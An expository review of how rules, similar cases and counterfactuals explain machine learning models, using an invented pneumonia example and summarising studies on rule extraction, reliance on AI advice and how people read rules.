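# Rules, similar cases and counterfactuals as explanations of machine learning models: when they help experts and when they mislead

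## The three kinds of explanation and the expert who reads them

A machine learning model learns from past examples to predict something about new ones, such as which borrowers will default or which patients will die. The most accurate models often combine their inputs through millions of numerical settings, too many for anyone to follow. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people an explanation they can follow. The most studied kind is the feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. On an image, researchers draw it as a saliency map (a heat map over the picture) or as a box. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, of which 58 used feature attributions. Only 14 used example cases, 10 used rules and 8 used counterfactuals, which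 describe a change that would have reversed the prediction.

Doctors and loan officers already reason with rules of thumb, remembered cases and what-ifs, so explanations in those forms seem likely to suit experts better than a column of scores. Whether they improve decisions, especially when the model is wrong, is mostly an empirical question, and there is little evidence for so large a field. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that included any kind of human study.

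### One prediction explained four ways

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model that gives each pneumonia patient a risk score between 0 and 1. The model uses four inputs: age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the oxygen in the blood as a percentage of the most it could carry) and whether the patient has asthma. A score above 0.50 counts as high risk, and the hospital admits high-risk patients. One patient is 71, breathes 31 times a minute, has a saturation of 90% and has no asthma. His score is 0.72, so the model predicts high risk.

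A rule explanation is an if-then statement giving conditions under which the model makes a certain prediction. One rule here might be that if the breathing rate is 30 or more and the saturation is 92% or less, the model predicts high risk. The rule's coverage is the share of all patients it applies to, say 12%. Its precision is the share of those covered patients for whom the model predicts high risk, say 90%. Precision here measures how well the rule matches the model's predictions, not how the patients fared. The rule leaves out age and asthma, so a doctor cannot tell from it which covered patients are in the 10% for whom the model does not predict high risk. It also gives no information about the 88% of patients it does not cover. A doctor who concludes from the rule that fast breathing means high risk, and expects the same prediction for a fast-breathing 30-year-old with a saturation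 of 97%, is overgeneralising, which means applying an explanation to cases for which it does not hold.

A similar-case explanation shows one or more past cases that resemble the present one by some measure of distance. The doctor might see the record of a 69-year-old without asthma who breathed 30 times a minute, had a saturation of 91%, and died. The explanation leaves out the measure itself, and another way of weighing age against breathing rate would have picked another patient. The doctor also can't tell how many equally close patients survived. Adding the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar real case with a different outcome, can show some of this. It might be a 70-year-old with almost the same readings who recovered at home. A prototype is a case chosen to represent a class or a group of cases, so a prototype of the high-risk class need not look much like this patient. For X-rays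 or tissue slides, the usual tool is content-based image retrieval, which takes an image as its query and returns the most similar images in a database.

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the model's prediction. For example, the model would have predicted low risk if this patient had breathed 23 times a minute. An oxygen saturation of 98% or a history of asthma would also have been enough, but a doctor who sees only the explanation about breathing wouldn't know that. The explanation also describes only the model's prediction, not the patient's actual risk. Giving him a sedative to slow his breathing would lower his predicted risk but might kill him.

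The feature attribution starts from the average patient's score of 0.30 and adds 0.24 for breathing rate, 0.12 for saturation, 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the absence of asthma, for a total of 0.72. All four inputs appear, but the scores alone do not show how far any of them would have to move to reverse the prediction. The asthma entry is easy to misread. It is small because few patients have asthma, so not having it barely distinguishes this man from the average. In this model, having asthma would lower his score by 0.25.

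That last fact should alarm a doctor, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Of the explanations above, only one of the three possible counterfactuals would have shown it to her.

### Models made of rules or cases, and explanations added afterwards

The asthma pattern has a real precedent. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A rule-learning system trained on one of the same datasets was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma have a lower risk. This pattern was in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they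 died less often than other patients. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. Because they could not tell what else the networks had learned, they used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, instead.

In that rule system, the rules were the model. Some models consist of cases in the same way. A nearest-neighbour model finds the past patients most similar to the new one and predicts the outcome most of them had. Showing the doctor the rule or the neighbours shows her the actual grounds for the prediction. With a neural network, a separate procedure has to produce the explanation afterwards, and that explanation may not match the model. One such procedure trains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation or surrogate gives the same prediction as the model it explains.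 At 93% fidelity, seven in every hundred patients receive an explanation for a prediction the model did not make.

A readable model also can't be relied on to show what an unreadable model learned from the same data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that in a later, more detailed readable model, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. According to the abstract, the 1990s neural network had probably learned this too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

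Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, as all four did for the 71-year-old. A global explanation describes the whole model, such as through a full list of rules or a set of prototypes for each class. Of the 82 medical studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 69 used only local explanations and four used only global ones. A doctor has time for a local explanation at the bedside, but the asthma problem is a fact about the whole model, and she could read dozens of local explanations for patients without asthma and never discover it.

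### How the model decides, and whether it is right

A doctor looking at the prediction may want to know how the model arrived at it, or whether this man really is in danger. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates the two questions with a picture in which every possible patient is a point on a sheet of paper. The task boundary is the line between patients who truly are at high risk and those who are not. The model boundary is the line between patients for whom the model predicts high risk and the rest. The model is wrong about the patients who fall between the two lines. If $f(x)$ is the true answer about patient $x$ and $g(x)$ is the model's prediction, these are the patients for whom $f(x) \neq g(x)$.

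How the model decides depends only on $g$, but whether its answer is right also depends on $f$. An explanation computed from the model alone can improve a reader's understanding of the model boundary. However, Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once she has seen the prediction, such an explanation cannot improve her understanding of the task boundary or of the model's errors unless she brings some knowledge of the task herself. Everything in the explanation derives from $g$, and they assume that the prediction is already the best estimate of the truth that $g$ can supply, so showing that the estimate is wrong requires a comparison with something outside the model.

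They illustrate this with an alien who reads no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien learns that the model links this string of symbols to the sports category, but not whether the article is about sport. A reader without medical knowledge is in much the same position with the pneumonia model. If he is told that asthma would have changed the prediction to low risk, he learns only a fact about the model, whereas a doctor would also know that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place for asthmatic patients.

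She still doesn't know that the prediction for this patient, who has no asthma, is wrong. To tell, she needs to know something relevant about his case, for example that the nurse counted his breaths just after he had climbed two flights of stairs. The counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on that count, so she can have it taken again. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge that can help here: whether an input is relevant at all, and in which direction it should push the prediction. They add that such knowledge may be mistaken.

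Their proof covers explanations that come from the model alone. A similar case with its recorded outcome seems to fall outside it, because what happened to a real patient is evidence about $f$. But that evidence can be weak. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people the two nearest training cases with their true labels. These examples served participants better than feature attributions did, yet copying the neighbours' labels would have given the right answer only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions. Records can also mislead collectively, as those of the asthmatic patients did. Their good outcomes were real but did not show how such patients would fare if sent home, which was what the hospital wanted to know.

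Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets the person check the answer. Their main example is a maze. If the program answers that a way through exists and draws the path, anyone can trace it in seconds, however unreliable the program. They sorted 29 published experimental results by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five where it did, person and program together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not. In the remaining three they did, but advice with a confidence score worked as well without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the results themselves, knowing how each had come out, and their list contains one test of nearest neighbours, one involving prototypes, and none of rules or counterfactuals. Unlike the path through the maze, none of the four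 explanations for the pneumonia patient lets the doctor confirm his risk on the spot.

### What counts as help

An explanation helps if people decide better with it, but overall accuracy alone is a poor measure of that. Suppose doctors judge 70 patients in 100 correctly and the model judges 80 correctly. If an explanation persuades the doctors to follow the model every time, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but they also make every one of the model's errors. Researchers therefore separately count over-reliance, which is following the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its advice when it is right.

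Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this into a pair of measures. Each participant first decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. Cases where the first decision and the advice agree drop out, because nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. In the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person began wrong and the advice was right.
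- Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person held on to the right answer, among those where the person began right and the advice was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. In the same paper's experiment, 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a model. Highlighting the influential words, a form of feature attribution, raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants did not reach complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either alone.

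The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples accepted right advice more often than people who saw feature attributions, but rejected wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. A single score would have hidden this, as the combined score for appropriate reliance did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Written explanations raised that score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. There was no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

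Liking an explanation, trusting the model and feeling that one understands it are also different things. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person can follow a banker's advice without trusting the banker. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they trusted and believed the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether they followed it when they should have. Medical studies nonetheless measure trust far more often than reliance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and two that measured reliance.

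### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is someone who knows the task boundary through training or practice, such as a chest physician rather than the engineer who built the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues divide expertise more finely into formal training, practical experience and personal experience, such as a patient's knowledge of her own illness. A medical student, for example, has formal training but little practical experience. Few people know both medicine and machine learning well. Nine of the 116 participant groups in the studies Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed did, though in most studies the researchers never asked the doctors what they knew about AI.

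Most experiments on reliance recruit people who are not experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used lay participants or paid online workers. If Chen, Feng and colleagues are right, explanations are least able to help people find errors when those people know little about the task, so a failure among online workers does not show that doctors would fail. A success would not necessarily carry over to doctors either, because lay studies favour tasks that anyone can attempt. Participants in the medical studies are more like the experts who would use the explanations, partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies with unsuitable participants. But these studies are smaller, averaging 34.5 people each, compared with about 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis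 reviewed.

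## How if-then rules are extracted from a model

A neural network contains numerical weights and no if-then statements, so a rule like the one for the pneumonia patient has to be constructed. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into two groups. Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's internal units and weights, while pedagogical methods use only its predictions for different inputs.

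### Reading the units or querying the network

A unit in a simple network adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the total is high enough. Suppose one unit in a pneumonia network adds 3 points for fast breathing, 2 for low saturation and 2 for old age, subtracts 2 for asthma, and switches on above 4 points. Three rules describe exactly when it switches on. Fast breathing with low saturation is enough in a patient without asthma, and so is fast breathing with old age. All three signs together are enough even in a patient with asthma. A decompositional method writes out such rules for every unit, then substitutes each layer's rules into the next layer's until only inputs and predictions remain.

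The number of possible input combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and twenty yes-or-no inputs already give more than a million. According to Geng and colleagues, this growth confines most methods that search through the combinations to very small networks. In their mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik add that several early methods assumed every internal unit to be roughly either on or off. The resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to follow.

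The TREPAN algorithm can submit any input to a neural network and get the network's prediction back. It uses these predictions to grow a decision tree, a flowchart of conditions with a prediction at the end of every branch. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point is an if-then rule.

TREPAN first runs the network on all the training examples and replaces the true outcomes with the network's predictions, because the tree has to imitate the network and not the world. Then it picks the end point where a further split could raise fidelity the most. It scores each end point $n$ as

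$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive there. An end point that receives 30% of patients and matches the network for 90% of them scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. It takes priority over one that receives 5% of patients and matches the network for only 60%, which scores 0.02.

To split the end point, TREPAN looks for the condition that best separates the network's high-risk predictions from its low-risk ones. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of examples here because every earlier split has divided them up. TREPAN avoids this by making up new patients who meet all the conditions on the path so far and getting the network's predictions for them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples for each split. It then tries to extend the best single condition into an "m-of-n" condition, such as at least two out of fast breathing,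 low saturation and old age. One weakness is that TREPAN draws each made-up value separately, so some of these patients will have combinations of readings that no real patient has.

TREPAN stops splitting a branch when it is very likely that nearly all cases reaching the end of that branch get the same prediction. In the experiments, it kept sampling until there was more than a 95% chance that at least 95% of those cases did. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 splits, because a tree that closely matches a network can be very large.

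On four datasets, the trees reached a fidelity of 85.7% to 95.9%. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the records 71.0%. The extracted tree therefore kept much of the network's advantage. The trees were also small. One for recognising protein-coding DNA had 10 splits, compared with 155 for the standard algorithm. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by size and did not test whether people understood the trees.

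Even at the 94.1% fidelity reached for heart disease, a doctor reading the tree couldn't tell for which patients it departed from the network.

### A rule for one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, make the same complaint about imitations of a whole model, and look instead for a rule around a single prediction. An anchor is a set of conditions $A$ that the present case $x$ meets, chosen so that the model's prediction almost always stays the same when the other features vary. If $f$ is the model and $z$ is a randomly drawn case that meets the conditions, then $A$ is an anchor when

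$$\text{prec}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\big) \geq \tau.$$

The user chooses the threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Coverage likewise becomes the probability that a randomly drawn case meets $A$.

Both numbers depend on how the method draws its samples. For tables of records, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the conditions in $A$ fixed and sample the rest of the row as a whole, which avoids many of the odd combinations that TREPAN produces. For text, they replace the other words with random words of the same grammatical type, preferring words with similar meanings. In their example, the model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the words "not" and "bad". The model will almost certainly predict a positive review if both words are present, but the anchor gives no information about the prediction if either is missing.

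For the pneumonia model, suppose the hospital runs it on the records of 1,000 patients. The rule "breathing rate at least 30 and saturation below 92%" covers 80 of them, and the model predicts high risk for 76 of those. Its coverage is 80/1,000 = 8% and its precision is 76/80 = 95%. The slightly looser rule from the earlier example also admitted patients with a saturation of exactly 92%. There are 40 of these, and the model predicts high risk for 32, which brings coverage up to 12% and precision down to 90%. Other changes to the conditions shift the numbers further:

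| Conditions | Patients covered | Predicted high risk | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing ≥ 30 | 200 | 150 | 20% | 75% |
| Breathing ≥ 30, saturation ≤ 92% | 120 | 108 | 12% | 90% |
| Breathing ≥ 30, saturation < 92% | 80 | 76 | 8% | 95% |
| Breathing ≥ 30, saturation < 92%, age ≥ 65 | 50 | 49 | 5% | 98% |
| Breathing ≥ 30, saturation < 92%, no asthma | 76 | 75 | 7.6% | 98.7% |

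Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its coverage. It usually raises precision, but the number of patients it excludes varies a lot. Requiring an age of at least 65 excludes 30 patients. Requiring the absence of asthma excludes only four and raises precision more, because three of the four exceptions to the rule were patients with asthma.

With $\tau$ at 0.95, however, a search for the widest anchor would return the rule without asthma, since that rule already qualifies and covers more patients. With $\tau$ at 0.98, it would return the asthma rule instead. A setting that the doctor probably never sees thus determines whether she gets a hint of the model's most dangerous flaw.

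### Why the search needs sampling

The 95% in the table is itself only an estimate. With 76 successes in 80 cases, the true precision could plausibly lie anywhere from about 88% to 98%. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for an anchor whose precision reaches the threshold with high probability,

$$P(\text{prec}(A) \geq \tau) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

with $\delta$ set to 0.05, and among all such anchors they want the one with the largest coverage. For the pneumonia rule, 80 cases are too few to settle the matter, so the algorithm would have to generate more patients and run the model on them.

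The algorithm can't estimate the precision of every possible rule. Each of a patient's values can be in the rule or left out, so 12 inputs allow 4,096 rules and 50 allow about a quadrillion. It instead starts from an empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. After each round it keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision and extends those, so one bad early choice is less likely to spoil the result.

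Even ranking the candidates takes many calls to the model, so the algorithm tries to use them where the ranking is still uncertain. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In the simplest version, the algorithm compares the candidate that currently looks best with the rival that could still turn out to be better. It draws one new case for each, runs the model on both and updates the two estimates. It repeats this until the rival could be better by at most 0.1. A candidate counts as an anchor once the lower end of its estimated range is above $\tau$. The algorithm keeps the anchor with the most coverage so far and drops every candidate with less, since adding conditions could only reduce a candidate's coverage further.

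The search took from a few seconds to a few minutes per prediction, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by storing rules and adapting them for new cases. The search may not find the anchor that covers the most cases. Its precision guarantee is statistical and applies only to cases sampled the way the search samples them. Showing that a rule holds for every possible input would require a formal proof.

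Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three models on each of three datasets (income, re-arrest and loan repayment). Average precision on new data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so the rules were mostly as precise as intended. But average coverage ranged from only 1.1% to 28.6%, so a person would need many such rules to understand a model as a whole. Choosing the rules well helps. For one re-arrest model, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors selected for little overlap covered about half.

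Anchors are least useful for borderline predictions. One model gave a man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, sex, occupation and marital status. A rule that specific describes hardly anyone else, though it does show that the case is close to the model's decision boundary.

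A very short anchor can be more revealing. For a system that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, one anchor was the single word "What". The system answered "dog" to nearly any question that began with it, including one about which floor the picture showed.

### A small tree around one case

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fit a tree, as TREPAN does, but only around one case. Their method, LORE, starts with copies of the case and alters them over ten generations. It swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random, and keeps the results most similar to the original. One run looks for 500 neighbours with the same prediction and another for 500 with the opposite prediction, so the neighbours are concentrated near where the prediction changes. LORE then trains a small decision tree to reproduce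 the model's predictions for these neighbours.

The path that the original case takes through this tree becomes the rule. LORE also finds the paths that lead to the opposite prediction, and returns those that require the fewest changes to the case as counter-rules. In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule is that the model refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of 900 or less. One counter-rule is that the model would approve the loan if the applicant's income were above 900, and another is that it would approve the loan if the applicant had a different kind of job. LORE discards two other paths to approval because each requires two changes.

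If the tree for the pneumonia patient split on asthma, it could yield the counter-rule that the model predicts low risk for an otherwise similar patient with asthma. The doctor would then see the flaw that the anchor left out.

Counter-rules are much less dependable than the rules, though. Across three datasets and three types of model, the prediction of LORE's tree matched the model's for the original case 96.2% of the time. When Guidotti and colleagues changed the case as a counter-rule prescribed, the two predictions matched only 58.8% of the time on average. The model would often still reject a loan applicant who followed such advice.

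In the same experiments, LORE's rules had about the same precision as anchors and consistently higher coverage. Both methods rely on random sampling and can return different rules for the same case on different runs, but LORE's rules were more stable. For one model trained on German credit records, the inputs mentioned in ten LORE rules for the same person had an average overlap of 0.82, where 1 means identical. For anchors it was 0.32. An expert who got two quite different rules for the same case might reasonably doubt both. Guidotti and colleagues calculated precision on neighbours that the algorithms had generated, so their figures do not show how the rules would do on real applicants. They left tests with people to future work.

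### When the rules are the model

A rule list needs no extraction, because the model consists of the rules. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give a small one for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic:

- If the passenger was an adult man, the probability of survival is 21%.
- Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in third class, it is 44%.
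- Otherwise, if the passenger travelled in first class, it is 96%.
- Otherwise, it is 88%.

The order of the lines matters because anyone who reads one alone will misinterpret it. The 96% applies only to women and children, since the first line already covers every adult man, including those in first class.

These percentages describe real outcomes, unlike the precision of an extracted rule. The 21% is an estimate of the share of the men who survived. Fidelity is 100% by construction, because there is no other model to be faithful to.

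The algorithm of Letham and colleagues builds such a list by first collecting every combination of a few conditions that enough people in the data meet. It then randomly moves, adds or removes rules, and tends to keep short lists that fit the outcomes well. They applied it to stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors commonly estimate this risk with the CHADS₂ score, which adds up points for five risk factors. Its developers calibrated the score on 1,733 patients, while Letham and colleagues had records of 12,586 patients with 4,148 possible factors. Their list predicted strokes more accurately than the score. They also point out that their Titanic list may be one of many equally good ones. A reader can trust it as an account of the model, but different rules might explain the same data.

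Ribeiro and colleagues extract approximate rules from opaque models because models made of rules are often not accurate enough, and because almost none suit text or images, where the number of possible inputs is huge. For hospital tables, the stroke results are evidence against the first reason. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) weakens the second, at least for simple text tasks. It describes a method in which a language model writes rules as Python code, here to extract the values a calculator needs from written notes. When the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rules, they found 91.4% of the requested values, and 96.1% of the values they returned were correct. However, readers have to follow code to understand the rules, and each type of value has its own set, built up over ten rounds.

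### Rules from transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets each word draw on the words before it. They are far too large for the old unit-by-unit methods. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) still examines a model's internals, but one small piece at a time. The paper studies GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and its "features", which are recurring patterns of internal activity that a separate algorithm picks out.

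Friedman and colleagues calculate from the weights how strongly the current word draws attention to an earlier word, and whether that earlier word then strengthens or weakens the feature. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might make the model more likely to continue with "English". "Montreal" followed by "speaks" might make "English" less likely, and they call this an absence rule. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that grows stronger the more often "games" has occurred.

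About 100 rules per feature of the form "city ... speaks" were enough to describe most features well, but the fit got worse in later layers. Over a quarter of the features, even in the first layer, had absence rules, which require that a certain word not appear. For example, one feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but only weakly if "twitter" appears in the text. People who study a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most tend to miss these rules, because those texts rarely contain the suppressing word. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate the strongest activations from none at all, and everything in between was left out. A hundred rules for one feature of a small, old model are also far from an explanation that a doctor could use.

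Geng and colleagues extracted rules for complete predictions from a transformer with 66 million parameters that classifies tweets as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. For each emotion, they chose the 15 internal units that best distinguished it from the others and set a threshold for each unit, turning every tweet into a pattern of on and off units. A decision tree condensed the patterns from the last layer into 114 rules, with four to six conditions each on average. The rules classified 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the transformer.

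Equal accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't establish fidelity, because two classifiers can be right equally often about different tweets. Geng and colleagues did measure fidelity on four simpler benchmarks with smaller networks, where it was between 90% and 93%. The bigger problem is that a condition about an internal unit means nothing to a reader. To put the rules into words, they hid words in the tweets and checked which ones turned a rule off when hidden. The translated rule for sadness, with conditions such as the word "sad" at the end of the tweet, had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses.) The translation still seems to have lost much of what the original rules captured.

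*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether content is harmful, and states them in terms of concepts rather than internal units. The rules have the form "IF this concept DESPITE that one". In an invented example, the model might flag a text if it contains instructions for violence, despite being fiction. For one judge with five billion parameters, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% across five datasets, compared with 34% to 71% for an earlier method on the same datasets.

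*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two classic routes. It reads variables from inside a language model trained to classify text, names each one after a word in the model's vocabulary, and fits a simple formula to the model's predictions. Across six tasks, the formulas had an average fidelity of 76.7% with one variable and 88.8% with 16. With 16 variables, fidelity ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam. These formulas are scorecards that add up weights, so they are closer to feature attributions than to rules. Actual if-then rules with at most five conditions had an average fidelity of 86.0%.

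The names of the variables are easy to misread. For the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" was active, apparently because of "soooo". On average, the named word appeared in the text for only 9.8% of activations. Someone who thought a rule about "amazing" referred to the word itself would misjudge most of the texts the rule applies to.

Average fidelity also does not show that the formulas match the classifiers less well on the classifiers' errors, where fidelity matters most. In the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong, the 16-variable formulas gave the same wrong answer only 66.2% of the time. In the rest, the formulas gave the right answer, so they could not explain the mistake. Even the agreement may owe little to imitation, since formulas fitted to the true labels with the same variables repeated 63.7% of the errors. But a program can automatically detect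 when a formula and its classifier disagree. They disagreed in about 11% of all cases and 34% of the classifiers' errors, so a disagreement is a reason to check the prediction again.

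## What people understand from a rule

The usual argument for showing people rules is that they can read a short rule correctly, that reading it correctly amounts to understanding the model, and that understanding the model helps them make better decisions with it. Researchers have often taken all of this for granted. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that papers on readable models commonly offer no evidence of readability beyond the researchers' own impression that the result makes sense. Experiments before and since suggest that people can mostly read rules, but there is much less evidence that this helps them understand a model or make better decisions.

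### Reading a rule correctly

The same rules can be written as lines of text, a tree or a decision table, which is a grid listing combinations of conditions with a prediction for each. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave people problems to solve with each format. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, and voted tables the easiest to use. According to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, larger models in the Huysmans study led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence, although the effect was weaker in some parts of the study.

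Tables are not always the best format. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment on investment strategies in which trees worked better than tables, and another in which structured text worked better than both when people had to pick out specific conditions. In a third, people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. This is consistent with the Titanic list, where a reader who skips the line about men will misunderstand the line about first-class passengers.

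Lage and colleagues studied more closely what makes a set of rules hard to read. They wrote rules about which foods or medicines suited particular aliens, a subject on which nobody could have prior knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables for an alien that was calm, or that was grumpy on a rainy day. Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, check someone else's recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict.

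New concepts slowed people down the most. Each additional concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before using the rules, added about six seconds. An extra line added about one second, and repeating a condition across several lines made no significant difference. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were written out wherever they applied. A term a doctor already knows, such as "sepsis", probably wouldn't slow her down in this way, but a label that an algorithm had made up might.

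None of these complications significantly changed how often people answered correctly. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked for accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer over the harder rules instead of getting them wrong. This is fairly good evidence that people can read short rules, and longer ones if they have time. But Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, and nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. Many of them were probably rushing to get paid, though some may have been unable to follow the rules.

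People also found what-if questions much harder than choosing a recommendation. When the experiment varied the length of the rules, the odds of answering a what-if question correctly were about a quarter of the odds of choosing the right recommendation in one domain, and less than a fifth in the other. A doctor faces a what-if question when she wonders what the model would predict if oxygen therapy raised her patient's saturation.

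### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

A person can apply a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore distinguish comprehensibility (how accurately people apply a rule to new cases) from plausibility (how likely they are to accept it). A shorter rule is easier to apply correctly, but people may be no more likely to accept it.

In one experiment, online workers compared pairs of rules that algorithms had learned, usually one short and one long, and judged which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long one was that a mushroom is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The two rules in a pair mostly applied to similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate.

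In 1,002 judgements, the workers showed no preference for short rules in any of the four domains. They found longer rules more plausible for mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between extra length and preference) and for the quality of living in cities (0.20). For traffic accidents and films, length made no clear difference.

Some of the preference for longer rules came from a misunderstanding of the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but a rule with two conditions applies only where both hold. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with workers who first had to pass test questions about rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. The preference for longer rules about cities disappeared (−0.03), but the one for mushrooms only fell to 0.28. With the new questions, the share of recruits who failed the entry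 quiz rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Some of them were no doubt careless, since the job paid seven cents a judgement, but these failure rates are still a worse sign for the readability of rules than anything in the alien experiments.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for long rules with the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The parallel is imperfect because adding a detail to a claim can never make the claim more probable, but adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its prediction more reliable, as "no asthma" did in the pneumonia example. People therefore aren't always wrong to find the longer rule more convincing. In this experiment the longer rules were generally no more reliable, but the workers had no way to know that.

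Another group did see figures for each rule about films. One rule was that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 518 out of 995, or 52%. The rival rule covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right about 29 out of 55, or 53%. A difference of one percentage point means nothing in a sample of 55, and the first rule rests on 18 times as many films. Across all the pairs, though, workers preferred rules with the higher percentage (0.24), and the number of cases had no detectable effect (−0.08, which could be chance). An expert who reads rules this way will be most impressed by narrow rules with high precision, which an anchor search with a strict threshold tends to produce.

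There is some evidence that experts, too, dislike short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues recount a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The doctors preferred to see how much each input counted for or against the diagnosis, which is close to a feature attribution. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models easier to understand on subjects the researchers expected them to know, and smaller models easier on subjects they were not expected to know.

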